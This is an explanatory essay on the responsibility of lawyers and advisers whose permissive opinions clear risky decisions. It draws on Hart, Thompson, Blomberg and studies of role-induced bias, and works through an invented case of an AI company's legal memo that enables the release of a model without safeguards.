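# The responsibility of advisers and lawyers whose opinions enable risky deployments

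## What does a permissive opinion do, and what kinds of responsibility are there?

Officials and executives often make dangerous decisions based on an opinion that someone else wrote. A minister asks a lawyer whether an order is legal, or a company asks a risk analyst whether a product is safe enough to sell. The adviser is the person whose opinion informs or clears the decision, and the decision-maker is the person who has the authority to make it and acts on the advice. If the act then hurts people, courts and philosophers differ on what the adviser is responsible for, partly because "responsible" has several meanings and people confuse them.

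The advice that matters most here is the permissive opinion, a legal or technical opinion that the rules allow a proposed act or that its risk is acceptable. It is weaker than a recommendation. *A theory of advice*, a philosophical paper, defines advising as communicating about an act in a way that intentionally presents it as "worth reasoning to" by the listener, which means roughly that the listener's own deliberation could well end in choosing that act. A lawyer who writes that a statute does not forbid a plan has not done this. She may think the plan is stupid, and even say so in the opinion. So an adviser who says "I never told them to do it" is often telling the truth. On this definition she may not even have given advice, although her opinion removed a reason for stopping.

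### Four things an opinion can do

The simplest use of an opinion is to inform the decision-maker's beliefs. The decision-maker does not know whether an act is lawful, or how likely it is to hurt someone, and asks someone who should know. If the opinion is wrong, the decision-maker now believes something false and may act on it in good faith.

An opinion can also provide a sign-off that a procedure requires regardless of what anyone believes. In the United States, the Office of Legal Counsel, a group of government lawyers who advise the executive branch, reviews every proposed executive order "for form and legality", according to the Justice Department's *Office of Legal Counsel*. Even a president who was already certain of the law would have to submit the order for review.

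A permissive opinion can also protect the people who act on it. A person facing prosecution or a lawsuit can cite the opinion in a reliance defence, the claim that they should be excused because they followed competent advice. In *Golden Shields*, Wendel, a legal scholar, argues that government opinions of this sort protect people because of the office that issued them, and that the quality of the legal analysis hardly matters.

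Finally, an opinion can quiet doubts. Decision-makers need other people to carry out their decisions, and a pilot or engineer who suspects something is wrong may refuse, resign or keep asking questions. A signed opinion from senior lawyers gives such a person grounds to carry on without having followed the reasoning.

A single memo can do all four. From early September 2025, the US military attacked boats it suspected of carrying drugs, with at least 19 strikes by mid-November, according to Reuters' *DOJ drafts legal opinion backing immunity for US troops* (2025). The Office of Legal Counsel had written a classified opinion supporting the strikes. It informed the government's view of the law by supplying the theory that the strikes were part of an armed conflict. The sign-off seems to have been more a custom than a strict requirement. Just Security, an outlet that covers national security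 law, notes that administrations often ask the office for written guidance before using force without congressional approval, and that the executive branch treats the answer as binding.

Three sources told Reuters that the legal justification made military personnel immune from prosecution. The New Republic's *Trump Boat Bombings Darken as Secret Memo Reveals Holes in Legal Case* describes a long section at the end of the memo on defences that officials or troops could use if they were prosecuted. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, called that untypical. It is also a little odd, because an opinion that an act is legal should not need to list defences for the people who commit it.

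The Intercept (2025) reported that the office produced the opinion while senior military and civilian lawyers were questioning whether the proposed strikes were lawful. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed the office, explains in Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield* that officers have a duty to obey orders and a duty to refuse patently illegal ones, and that an opinion that the operation is lawful removes the conflict. Much of this account rests on unnamed officials because the administration had not released the opinion when the reporters wrote.

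An opinion can perform some of the four functions without performing the others. A badly argued memo fails to inform, but it may protect and reassure people just as well as a good one. Someone who asks only whether the adviser got the law right will therefore miss much of what the adviser did.

### The adviser's neighbours

Three other roles are similar to the adviser's, and the same lawyer or engineer may fill more than one of these roles in a single week.

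An advocate arguing one side before a judge can be bold, because opposing counsel will attack the argument, the judge will weigh it, and a higher court may correct the judge. Private advice often gets none of these checks before the client acts on it. Wendel says that lawyers who advise are, in a very significant sense, "private law-givers", and he objects when they describe advising as zealous advocacy.

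An approver holds a veto. If an inspector refuses to certify an aircraft, for example, it stays on the ground. An adviser can object, but the decision-maker can still go ahead. Sign-off rules blur this distinction because some require only that an opinion exist, while others require that it be favourable. The adviser has a veto only under the second kind of rule.

A planner designs the act. A lawyer who tells a company that its merger needs a permit is advising. If she then works out how to split the merger into pieces too small to need one, she has started planning, even if she labels the result a "legal opinion".

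### Kinds of responsibility

In the 1960s the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several meanings of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* retells. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first use of "responsible" refers to a duty he had before he left port, and the second means that he caused the loss. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adopted Hart's scheme in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* and wrote out conditions for each sense.

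Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened. Porter and colleagues use a low standard, counting any act that was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. It need not be the main cause, and a storm can be causally responsible for a shipwreck. Causes also differ in weight, and Engl (2022), in *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution*, proposes a way to measure the difference. He starts from an old puzzle in which a traveller is about to cross a desert. One enemy poisons his water, another empties the bottle, and the traveller dies of thirst. He would have died even if either enemy had held back, so neither seems to have made the difference.

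Engl solves this by asking how many other people's choices would have to change before this person's choice became decisive. The more changes it takes, the smaller the person's share of causal responsibility. Each enemy is one change away, so each bears part of it. Someone whose choice was already decisive bears it in full, and two people can each bear it in full if the outcome needed both of them. Engl combines this after-the-fact measure with the chance of harm at the moment of choosing. If two people each fire a gun and hit a bystander, the one whose shot was more likely to hit bears more responsibility.

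Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. A lifeguard has it even on a day when nobody swims. Porter and colleagues add that a role can be badly defined, as when a company tells an engineer to deliver on time and to make sure the product is safe, and the two duties conflict. Roles also affect which cause people single out after something goes wrong. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson gives the example of an oil company executive who contributed less to a disaster than the rig workers did. If the executive's failure was a dereliction of duty, it may still be fair to name it among the most important causes.

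A person is morally responsible for an act or outcome if they can fairly be blamed or praised for it. Porter and colleagues require that the person was a cause of it, could have refrained, and was in a position to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires that the person failed to meet a duty or an expected standard of care. Suppose a pharmacist hands out the wrong pills because someone swapped the labels overnight. She caused the poisoning but is not to blame for it. She would be to blame if she had noticed that the pills were the wrong colour and handed them over anyway.

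People are answerable when they can properly be asked to explain and justify their part in something, whether or not blame follows. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, bases his account of responsibility on the ability to explain oneself as a rational being. He thinks people can do this only by offering a justification or an excuse. A justification gives reasons that made the act right. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but gives good reasons for the fear or confusion that led to it. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies during an operation owes the family an account of why she operated, but if her reasons were good, no blame need follow.

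Some writers don't distinguish answerability from blame. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and military AI, reproduces a list that reduces moral responsibility to a single question about who is accountable or answerable. The distinction is useful for advisers because an adviser may owe an explanation long before anyone has shown that she did wrong. Thompson writes in *Restoring Responsibility* that people with power owe a justification to those whom their decisions significantly affect. For an adviser, the people who may ask for one usually include many besides the client.

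Legal liability is exposure to punishment, damages or professional discipline under the law. A crime generally requires a forbidden act committed with a guilty state of mind. Someone suing for negligence must show a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. Liability and blame can fall on different parties. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only one held criminally liable. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, although Porter and colleagues point to well-documented engineering failures. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that under vicarious responsibility, the law can also hold people liable for harm they did nothing to bring about. The usual case is an employer who pays for an employee's carelessness.

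### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, an AI company has a safety framework, as many developers do. The framework is the company's own published rules on what tests and safeguards a model needs before release. One clause requires extra safeguards for any model that can carry out serious cyberattacks "without human direction". The company's newest model does very well on hacking tests.

The company's counsel writes a memo concluding that the clause does not apply, because users have to press a button to confirm each stage of a task and so a human directs the model. A risk analyst reports that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's procedure requires both papers on file but does not require them to be favourable, and the executive in charge may overrule either. She reads them and releases the model without the extra safeguards. Three months later, criminals use it to shut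 down a hospital's systems, confirming each stage as required, and patients die. The extra safeguards would probably have stopped the attack.

Counsel's memo served all four purposes. It gave the executive an interpretation of the clause and something to show an investigator. It also completed a step in the procedure and reassured engineers who had assumed that the clause covered exactly this model. Neither counsel nor the analyst designed the release or had the power to veto it.

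The case does not specify whether counsel believed the memo, what the analyst had time to test, or whether the executive would have gone ahead over an objection. If she would have held the model back had either paper been unfavourable, both papers were decisive. On Engl's measure, applied after the deaths, neither author's causal share is then reduced by the other's contribution. If she would have found another lawyer, counsel's share is smaller.

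### The common view, and Thompson's objection

Most people would probably blame the executive first. In an earlier essay, *The Responsibility of Advisers* (2004), Thompson observed that people commonly assume advisers to government officials have no responsibility for the consequences of decisions taken on their advice, and blame the official if things turn out badly. They make an exception for an adviser who deceives the official or does some other wrong that the official could not be expected to allow for. This view has not always prevailed. Thompson recounts that Chinese emperors' ministers could reportedly expect to have their feet cut off or be pickled in brine when the emperors' decisions went wrong.

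Thompson rejects three claims, about cause, intention and role, that people use to clear advisers of moral responsibility. The first is, roughly, that the official who made the decision caused the outcome and the adviser did not. The second is that an adviser who never meant the harm does not share the blame for it. The third is that an adviser who did what the job requires has nothing further to answer for. Thompson thinks each claim may be useful if substantially modified, but he objects that each takes one feature of the relationship between adviser and official and makes it the only test. He also confines himself to one kind of adviser, because he suspects that a general theory has to be built piece by piece. His conclusions about a president's advisers may therefore not apply to a company lawyer interpreting a clause.

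## Does the decision-maker's free choice relieve the adviser of responsibility?

Counsel in the hospital case has a defence that doesn't depend on the quality of her memo. The executive was a competent adult with the authority to overrule her lawyers. Nobody threatened or tricked her, and she could have decided not to deploy the model. Counsel only wrote a memo, which hurt nobody until the executive decided to act on it. The executive's decision was an intervening choice, meaning a free decision by a second person that comes between a first person's act and the harm.

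The defence is partly about causes and partly about respect for the executive. If everyone who gave her a reason to release the model shared the blame for releasing it, we would come close to treating her choice as determined by their advice. Treating her as a free agent means treating the decision and its consequences as hers. The defence also protects people who give honest answers. A lawyer who correctly tells a client that the tax code allows an unusual arrangement could hardly do her job if she were responsible for everything the client then did with the money.

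### The autonomy doctrine

Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best known version of this argument in *Causation in the Law*. Suppose a man drops a cigarette in a dry wood, and just as the flames are dying a stranger pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré thought that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not. People ordinarily stop tracing causes backwards when they reach someone who did the harm freely and deliberately.

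Anglo-American criminal law contains a similar rule, the autonomy doctrine. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, quotes a summary of it by the legal scholar Glanville Williams. The second actor replaces the first as the responsible one if he is old enough, of sound mind, fully aware of what he is doing, and not under pressure that the first actor created. (Courts can still convict some helpers as accomplices, under separate rules.)

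This defence requires the executive to have been fully aware of what she was doing, which is a problem for advisers. She relied on counsel to find out whether the clause applied, so if the memo was wrong, she was not fully aware, because of the memo. The defence therefore works best for advisers who got the answer right, and they are the ones who need it least. Counsel could reply that the executive knew the facts, including how well the model had done on hacking tests, and was mistaken only about the rules. That may be enough for counsel, but it doesn't help the risk analyst, because if the analyst's estimate was wrong, the executive was mistaken about the facts too.

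A court that finds someone did not cause a death may still accept that the person's act played a part in it. Simester, in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, describes causation doctrines as the standard way criminal law attributes a result to a defendant. He contrasts this with the Christchurch earthquake of February 2011, which caused buildings to collapse and people to die, although nobody could hold an earthquake responsible. A judge who applies the autonomy doctrine is deciding whom to hold responsible for the death.

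In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) holds officials responsible for outcomes insofar as they caused them and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. An official can meet these criteria without being the last cause or the only one. The executive's choice makes her responsible, but counsel's memo is still one of the causes of the release.

Thompson can accept that most people will blame the executive more. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), a psychology paper, predicts that people assign more responsibility to whoever makes a decision than to whoever plans and carries it out. Its example is an accident in which the oil company BP decided what to do and its contractor Halliburton did the planning and the work. BP carried more of the legal responsibility, but not all of it. Halliburton was not an adviser, so the example applies only partly here.

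### Blomberg's symmetry argument

Olle Blomberg, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, goes further than Thompson. He argues that a person can be fully to blame for what someone else freely and intentionally does, in the same way that she is to blame for the results of her own acts. He uses two stories to make the argument.

In the first story, Testimony, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the lover of a gunman named Omar, who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting a 0.8 chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar feels a desire for revenge that he could resist, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone dead. In the second story, Lone Killer, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of success.

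Blomberg starts with acts a person controls directly, such as making a decision or moving a finger. In his view, a person is responsible for such an act if she does it freely, knows what she is doing, understands its moral significance, is capable of moral feelings such as guilt and indignation, and has motives that are her own, not planted in her by someone who bypassed her reason. She is to blame if the act is also wrong and shows ill will, indifference or a lack of concern for others.

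Almost everything people care about happens after that first movement. In Lone Killer, a passing bird could stop the bullet after Stringer pulls the trigger. He can be responsible for the death only if his responsibility for pulling the trigger extends to its result. Blomberg therefore proposes that someone who is responsible for an act is also responsible for an outcome, and for bringing it about, if the act caused the outcome in roughly the way she intended and foresaw. He gives a parallel principle for blame.

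He then applies the same principles to both stories. Stringer flexes a finger in Lone Killer and moves his lips and vocal cords in Testimony. In both he acts freely and out of ill will, and the movement leads to Mouzone's death along the route he planned. The only difference is that the route goes through a gun in Lone Killer and through Omar in Testimony. Stringer is therefore fully to blame for the killing in both stories, and Omar is also fully to blame in Testimony.

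The argument assumes that luck can affect what people are to blame for. Blomberg states this assumption but does not defend it. Some philosophers deny it and think that a person is responsible only for what she directly controls. On their view, Stringer is not to blame for the death even when he fires the gun himself, and the executive is not to blame for the deaths at the hospital, so nobody can use the view to clear advisers in particular.

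Some philosophers object that nobody can cause another person's free act. Blomberg replies that this would make it hard to explain ordinary exchanges, such as asking for directions and getting them. He also imagines that Stringer poisons Mouzone's food while Omar holds the antidote. Omar can decide whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if he does nothing, Stringer's poison has still caused the death.

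Another objection is that Stringer's responsibility for Omar's act is only second-class, because he inherits it from something he did earlier. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian also inherits his responsibility from his decision to drink, and people tend to blame him less than a murderer. Blomberg answers that the driver deserves less blame because he was only reckless. If he had got drunk in order to run people over, the killing would be as bad as any other murder. This seems right, but it slightly reduces the blame on careless advisers, who are more like the ordinary drunk driver than like Stringer.

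Marius Usher, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias worry that responsibility needs a sturdier connection than the one between Stringer's act and Omar's. A bullet does much the same thing in a wide range of circumstances, whereas Omar might go home if he saw a police car outside Mouzone's house. Blomberg accepts that people are often less predictable than guns, but he notes that agreements and chains of command make them more predictable. An executive who has followed counsel's advice every time for ten years is a fairly sturdy link. Blomberg also thinks that foresight matters more than sturdiness. If Stringer somehow knew exactly what Omar would do, the fact that Omar might have done otherwise on a different day would not excuse Stringer.

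Blomberg finally argues against the autonomy doctrine itself. He changes Testimony so that Stringer lies and uses fabricated evidence to frame Mouzone for a murder that never happened. Most people would now blame Stringer for Omar's killing of Mouzone. Yet Stringer foresees Omar's reaction just as well when he tells the truth, so Blomberg thinks there is no good reason to blame him only when he lies. Blomberg allows that the doctrine may still be sensible legal policy, because courts can rarely tell afterwards what someone like Stringer foresaw, and a lie or a threat is useful evidence that he meant harm.

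Blomberg, like many other philosophers, rejects what he calls the "pie model", in which each wrong comes with a fixed amount of blame and a larger share for one person leaves less for the others. Clearing Stringer when he tells the truth is appealing partly because Omar, who knew everything, seems to take all the blame. But each person's blame depends on the attitudes that the wrong shows in that person. If Omar kills with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, the brutality counts against Omar alone.

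In one set of experiments, participants judged people who did something immoral under a constraint that a third party had created. The third party's intentions affected how much participants blamed the person who acted, but only when the act precisely matched what the third party intended. *Manipulating Morality*, which reports the experiments, traces this effect to a belief that the third party was controlling the person who acted. Participants may therefore have been changing their minds about who was in control, even though ordinary judgments sometimes look like dividing a fixed amount of blame.

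### Advisers who do not want the harm

Stringer is a poor analogy for most lawyers. He wants Mouzone dead, while counsel presumably wanted to answer a question and perhaps to please her employer. He also gives Omar a new motive, whereas the executive already wanted to release the model and counsel removed a reason not to.

Blomberg's principle covers only results that a person intended, so it does not apply to counsel. But he offers it as a sufficient condition, so failing to meet it does not clear her. He thinks that people who recklessly or negligently bring about others' wrongs can also be responsible for them, though less than fully to blame. He discusses a case from the philosopher Holly Smith in which a doctor carelessly fails to tell a colleague that a standard treatment for premature babies has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment, and it harms a baby. Smith blames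 the doctor for the harm, and Blomberg also blames him for the colleague's use of the treatment. The doctor is much more like an ordinary adviser than Stringer is.

Blomberg adapted his principle from one by Carolina Sartorio, which requires only that the person foresaw the result. On her version, an adviser who expected the harm but did not want it is also responsible for it. Under either version, the executive's freedom does not by itself clear counsel of responsibility. How much she is to blame depends largely on what she knew and what she intended.

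### Authorisation, joint agency and contribution

David Atenasio, as Blomberg reports his view, thinks that one person can be responsible for another's act, but only if she authorised the other to act on her behalf. Normally the client authorises the lawyer to act, not the other way round, so on this view counsel is not responsible for the release. But the company may well be responsible for the memo, because counsel wrote it on the company's behalf.

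Eric Wiland requires a kind of joint agency in which one person takes direction from another. A permissive opinion gives no direction, because it is not even a recommendation. A lawyer who has started planning steps that the executive then follows could meet this condition.

Blomberg thinks these ties matter only because they help a person predict what someone else will do. If Stringer, a gang leader, orders a subordinate to kill Mouzone, his authority makes him responsible because it lets him foresee that the subordinate will obey. Blomberg also points to people who publish a political activist's identity online, hoping that strangers will attack her. They don't authorise or direct anyone, but it would be strange to say that the attack has nothing to do with them. Atenasio could answer that they are responsible for publishing her identity, which is bad enough in itself.

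That answer is close to the position Gardner (2007) defends in *Complicity and Causality*. Each person answers for her own acts, including her acts of contributing to what other people do. In Gardner's terms, a principal commits the wrong, and an accomplice makes her difference to the world by affecting the difference the principal makes. Gardner (2008) adds in *Moore on Complicity and Causality* that accomplices make several types of causal contribution. This suits advice, which can contribute in quite different ways, such as by supplying a motive or removing an obstacle.

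Gardner uses a promise to show how a decision can belong to one person and still concern everyone. If he promises to submit a paper, only he can keep the promise, but others can remind or help him, and they may have as much reason as he does to care whether he keeps it. He thinks the same about avoiding wrongs. People should usually concentrate on their own conduct, but mainly because they are better placed to prevent their own wrongs than anyone else's. They know more about their own plans, and interfering with others is burdensome and often fails. These reasons hardly apply to counsel, because she has read the clause and the company has asked her what it means.

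In practice, Gardner and Blomberg largely agree that it is not enough for counsel to say the executive made the decision. Gardner thinks she has to justify writing the memo, given what it was likely to lead to, and Blomberg thinks she may have to justify the release as well.

### "Someone else would have written it"

Advisers can also offer the excuse that the company would have found a different lawyer if the first one had refused. This excuse does not depend on any theory of free choice.

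Suppose the executive can waive the paperwork and release the model without a memo. In this invented example, she releases it with probability 0.9 if she has a permissive memo and 0.6 if she has none. A release leads to serious harm with probability 0.1. The chance of serious harm is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 with the memo and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 without it, so the memo raises it by 0.03.

Now suppose that if counsel refuses, another lawyer will write the same memo with probability 0.8. If she refuses, the chance of a release is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the chance of harm is 0.084. Her refusal lowers the risk of harm by only 0.006, a fifth of the 0.03 that the memo adds.

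In a hypothetical group of a thousand companies in this position, each with a permissive memo on file, about ninety will cause serious harm. Sixty of them would have done so without any memo. Another twenty-four would have done so even if the first lawyer had refused, because a second lawyer would have written the memo. The first lawyer's refusal would have prevented the harm in the remaining six cases, but nobody can tell afterwards which six they were.

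Counsel's blame should not be proportional to the risk her refusal would remove. A proportional rule would give her a fifth of the blame she would deserve if no other lawyer were available, but it would clear her completely if a replacement were certain, because her refusal would then remove no risk. It would clear the second lawyer too, because counsel would be the replacement if that lawyer refused. Yet if these are the only two lawyers available and both refuse, the risk falls by the full 0.03. A proportional rule also makes lawyers less blameworthy as their profession gets worse, because each of them has more colleagues who would do the same.

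The excuse also confuses whether counsel contributed to the release with whether the release would have happened without her. Gardner asks, "How do my hands get dirty if the wrongdoing is out of my hands?" and concludes that nobody can take part in a wrong without contributing causally to it. Other philosophers think that complicity needs no causal difference. Either view counts against counsel, because hers was the memo that the executive actually read. By the low standard that Porter and colleagues use, the memo can be a cause of the release even if it was not indispensable because a colleague would have written the same thing.

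The colleague who would have signed instead also doesn't change what the memo shows about counsel. Suppose a rival of Stringer's was going to tell Omar the truth that same evening. Stringer would still have set out to get Mouzone killed and succeeded. On Blomberg's account of blame, it is hard to see why the rival's plan should make Stringer less blameworthy. Counsel's attitudes are probably much less bad than Stringer's, but they too are the same whether or not a colleague would have signed.

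The 0.006 does matter to what counsel should do. If she would lose her job for refusing and her family would be left without an income, it is relevant that refusing would achieve so little. But she should be suspicious of the 0.8 chance of a replacement, since she has an obvious motive to guess high. If the chance of a replacement is r, her refusal removes 0.03 × (1 − r), which is 0.021 if r is really 0.3. Her refusal might also lower r, because the next lawyer may wonder why the first one said no.

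The excuse also compares writing the memo only with stepping aside, when counsel could have written that the clause does apply. Suppose an adverse opinion would lower the chance of a release to 0.5, even allowing for an executive who seeks a second opinion. The chance of harm is then 0.05, which is 0.04 lower than with the permissive memo. That reduction is more than six times what counsel achieves by refusing to write anything. If these numbers are roughly right, the argument that someone else would have written the memo gives counsel a fairly good reason not to resign quietly, but little reason to write it.

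### The problem of many hands

Large decisions usually need more than one opinion. Suppose a release needs clearance from a lawyer, a risk analyst, an outside evaluator and a security engineer. Any of them can stop it by withholding clearance, so they are approvers as well as advisers. All four clear the model, and harm follows.

If the other three have given their clearance and the executive is ready to go ahead, each person's refusal would have removed the whole 0.1 chance of harm. The four contributions add up to 0.4, four times the actual risk. The individual contributions of the two interchangeable lawyers added up to zero, although together the lawyers added 0.03 to the risk. The difference a person makes therefore cannot be her share of a fixed total, which is another reason to distrust the pie model. On Engl's measure, too, each of the four bears a full causal share, because each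 clearance was decisive.

The four are unlikely to feel this way. The lawyer may have assumed that the engineer would catch any serious danger, and the engineer may have assumed that the lawyer had read the rules. An investigator will find that each of the four did something small and fairly ordinary. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. Because many people contribute in many ways to what a government or company does, it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

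People commonly blame whoever is at the top (the hierarchical model) or the organisation as a whole (the collective model). Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* argues that both models distort the idea of responsibility. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) notes that leaders who announce that they take responsibility typically suffer few consequences, at least in politics. The announcement also often cuts short the search for anyone else who was responsible. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson accepts fining organisations but objects to stopping there, partly because individual members bear many of the consequences anyway.

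He thinks investigators can find responsible individuals more often than these models suggest, if they describe the outcome precisely enough. Perhaps nobody in particular caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but someone may well have caused the failure to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the hospital case, "patients died after a cyberattack" is similarly broad. Investigators can quickly trace a more precise outcome, "the company released the model without the extra safeguards", to the executive, the counsel and the analyst.

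Thompson also limits ignorance as an excuse. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, because some kinds of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. By the same reasoning, counsel can be responsible without having foreseen an attack on a hospital, because people who want to commit a crime will obviously press a button to confirm that they want to. Thompson adds that calling one official more responsible than another does not imply, as it would in law, that they should pay compensation in the same proportions.

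The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, by contrast, deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission, a serious concern for a bipartisan body. Thompson thinks avoiding blame had a major drawback. The report contained sentences such as "information was not shared", so readers who wanted to prevent the next failure could not tell whose job needed to change. He argues that investigators need to know who did what, even if they do not want to punish anyone.

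Thompson concedes that personal responsibility eventually runs out. Even after investigators have blamed everyone as much as they deserve, the harm may still exceed the sum of what those people did. This may not trouble someone who rejects the pie model, since they don't think blame has to add up to a fixed total. The practical problem is that an organisation can remain dangerous even when no member has done anything very bad. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint specific people to monitor their structure and recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. At the company with four clearances, that person's job would include noticing that each of the four thought one of the others had checked whether pressing a button counts as human direction.

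## How do the adviser's knowledge and purpose affect the share of blame?

The second of the three claims that Thompson rejects is that advisers are responsible only for what they intend. Thompson rejects it because it makes intention the only test. Many people accept this claim, and each of the four people who cleared the model could also appeal to it by saying that they never wanted anyone to get hurt.

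An adviser's blame depends partly on what she intended. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy knows it will make the patient sick, but nobody considers her a poisoner, because her purpose is to treat the cancer. Most useful advice has bad side effects that the adviser can foresee. If advisers had to answer for all of them as though they had wanted them, they would hardly dare to give any advice.

But advisers almost never intend harm. Counsel wants to answer the question and please her employer, so a test of intention alone would clear nearly every adviser in advance, including one who knew that people would die. Claims about intention are also easy to make and hard to disprove. Counsel can say that she intended only to interpret a clause, which is true in a sense of almost any lawyer who writes a memo. The doctor is excused partly because she didn't aim at the sickness, but also because the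 treatment is worth it for the patient, who agreed to it. The patients in the hospital got nothing from the release of the model, and nobody asked for their agreement.

### Five states of mind

Suppose the memo, the release and the deaths stay the same, and only counsel's state of mind changes. Criminal lawyers commonly distinguish purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, and the same scale is useful for assessing blame.

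If counsel acts with purpose, she wants the harm. She may have a grudge against the hospital and hope that someone will attack it. She is then much like Stringer, who told Omar the truth to get Mouzone killed. A more realistic counsel owns shares and wants the company to break its own rule because the safeguards would delay the launch. She doesn't want anyone to die, but she wants the breach that makes deaths likely.

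If the adviser acts with knowledge, she is practically certain that the clause covers the model and that someone will use it for a serious attack. She would be glad to be wrong, but she writes the memo anyway because the executive expects it. She is probably a little less to blame than someone who wanted the attack, but she has still put avoiding trouble at work ahead of strangers' lives.

A reckless counsel thinks there is perhaps a one in four chance that she has misread the clause, and she knows the model did well on the hacking tests, but she leaves her doubt out of the memo. One more sentence would have let the executive consider that doubt when deciding.

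A negligent counsel never considers that criminals can press a button too, though a careful lawyer would have thought of it or asked an engineer. Some philosophers doubt that pure negligence deserves any blame, since nobody decides not to think of something. But counsel did decide how long to spend on the memo and whom to ask.

In the last version, she makes a blameless error. She asks the people who drafted the clause, and they tell her they meant a confirmation button. The engineers mistakenly assure her that users will have to make real choices at every stage. She has no doubts left to report, and patients still die. She is not to blame, but she is answerable. The families are entitled to ask how she reached her conclusion, and she can give them a good answer.

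Counsel may also know about the rule without knowing about the danger. If she is certain that the clause applies but honestly thinks it is far too cautious, she has knowingly helped the company break its rule and may have been only negligent about the deaths. The risk analyst could easily know about the danger without knowing about the rule.

### Advisers who talk themselves into it

The hardest case lies between negligence and recklessness. Counsel knows that the executive wants to release the model this month. She reads the clause, finds the argument about the button convincing and stops looking. She would have found the same argument weak if the company had wanted the clause to apply. She isn't lying, because she believes the memo. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion affects which evidence a person looks for and how strictly she judges it.

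This is hard to measure in practising lawyers. UC Irvine describes a survey of 481 American lawyers with cases they expected to go to trial, in which 44 percent of the outcomes fell short of the minimum goal the lawyer had set. This suggests overconfidence, but lawyers may choose clients they already believe in.

Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, avoided this problem by studying two years of moot court competitions at four American law schools, in which students argue mock appeals. The students got their sides more or less at random, yet afterwards they overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had drawn. The overconfident students also tended to do worse as advocates, according to their legal writing instructors.

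Those students had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found a similar bias even though most of his students had spent 40 minutes or less on theirs. He divided 391 law students into groups of three to argue an insider trading case, with one student representing the government, one representing the defendant and one acting as a judge. The students then predicted the winner in an anonymous survey. About 50 percent of those representing the government thought it would win, compared with 20 percent of those representing the defendant and 40 percent of the judges.

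In the last two semesters, half of the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect, although the sample was too small to rule out a fairly large one. Spamann notes that a gap of 30 percentage points is consistent with 70 percent of the students being unbiased.

Experienced professionals seem to have the same problem. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five accounting problems that the rules didn't clearly settle. The half who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the half who imagined working for an outside investor. An auditor's job is quite close to counsel's, because an auditor usually decides whether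 the rules allow what the client proposes rather than working out the accounts herself.

A difference of eight percentage points is not huge, but the client was imaginary, and the auditors had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", which must have put them on their guard. In two further experiments, ordinary volunteers played advisers to the buyer or seller of a company. Their private estimates of its value were also biased, even though they could earn money by being accurate. Moore and his colleagues conclude that the volunteers believed their own biased assessments.

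The effect can be larger when the client seems real. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how dangerous offenders were. All read the same files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. Not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

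Trying harder to be accurate may not help much either. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions that assign sides at random. The debaters came to believe their own side's case, though less strongly than people do in laboratory studies. The effect persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and even when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

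The bias may not come from wanting the client to win. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" because the bias persists after people have left the role and have nothing more to gain from it. Perhaps arguing for one side makes its arguments easier to remember. If so, a lawyer who spends a month helping with the launch and then writes an opinion about it that is meant to be neutral may be biased even if she doesn't care whether the launch goes ahead. She would have shown less ill will than someone who stretched the clause's meaning to get a bonus.

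### Does sincerity excuse a biased inquiry?

The best argument for excusing counsel is that she could not see the bias from the inside. It seems unfair to blame someone for failing to do what she could not do. Lepora and Goodin (2013) accept this principle in *On Complicity and Compromise*, where they hold that a person should have known something only if she could have found it out.

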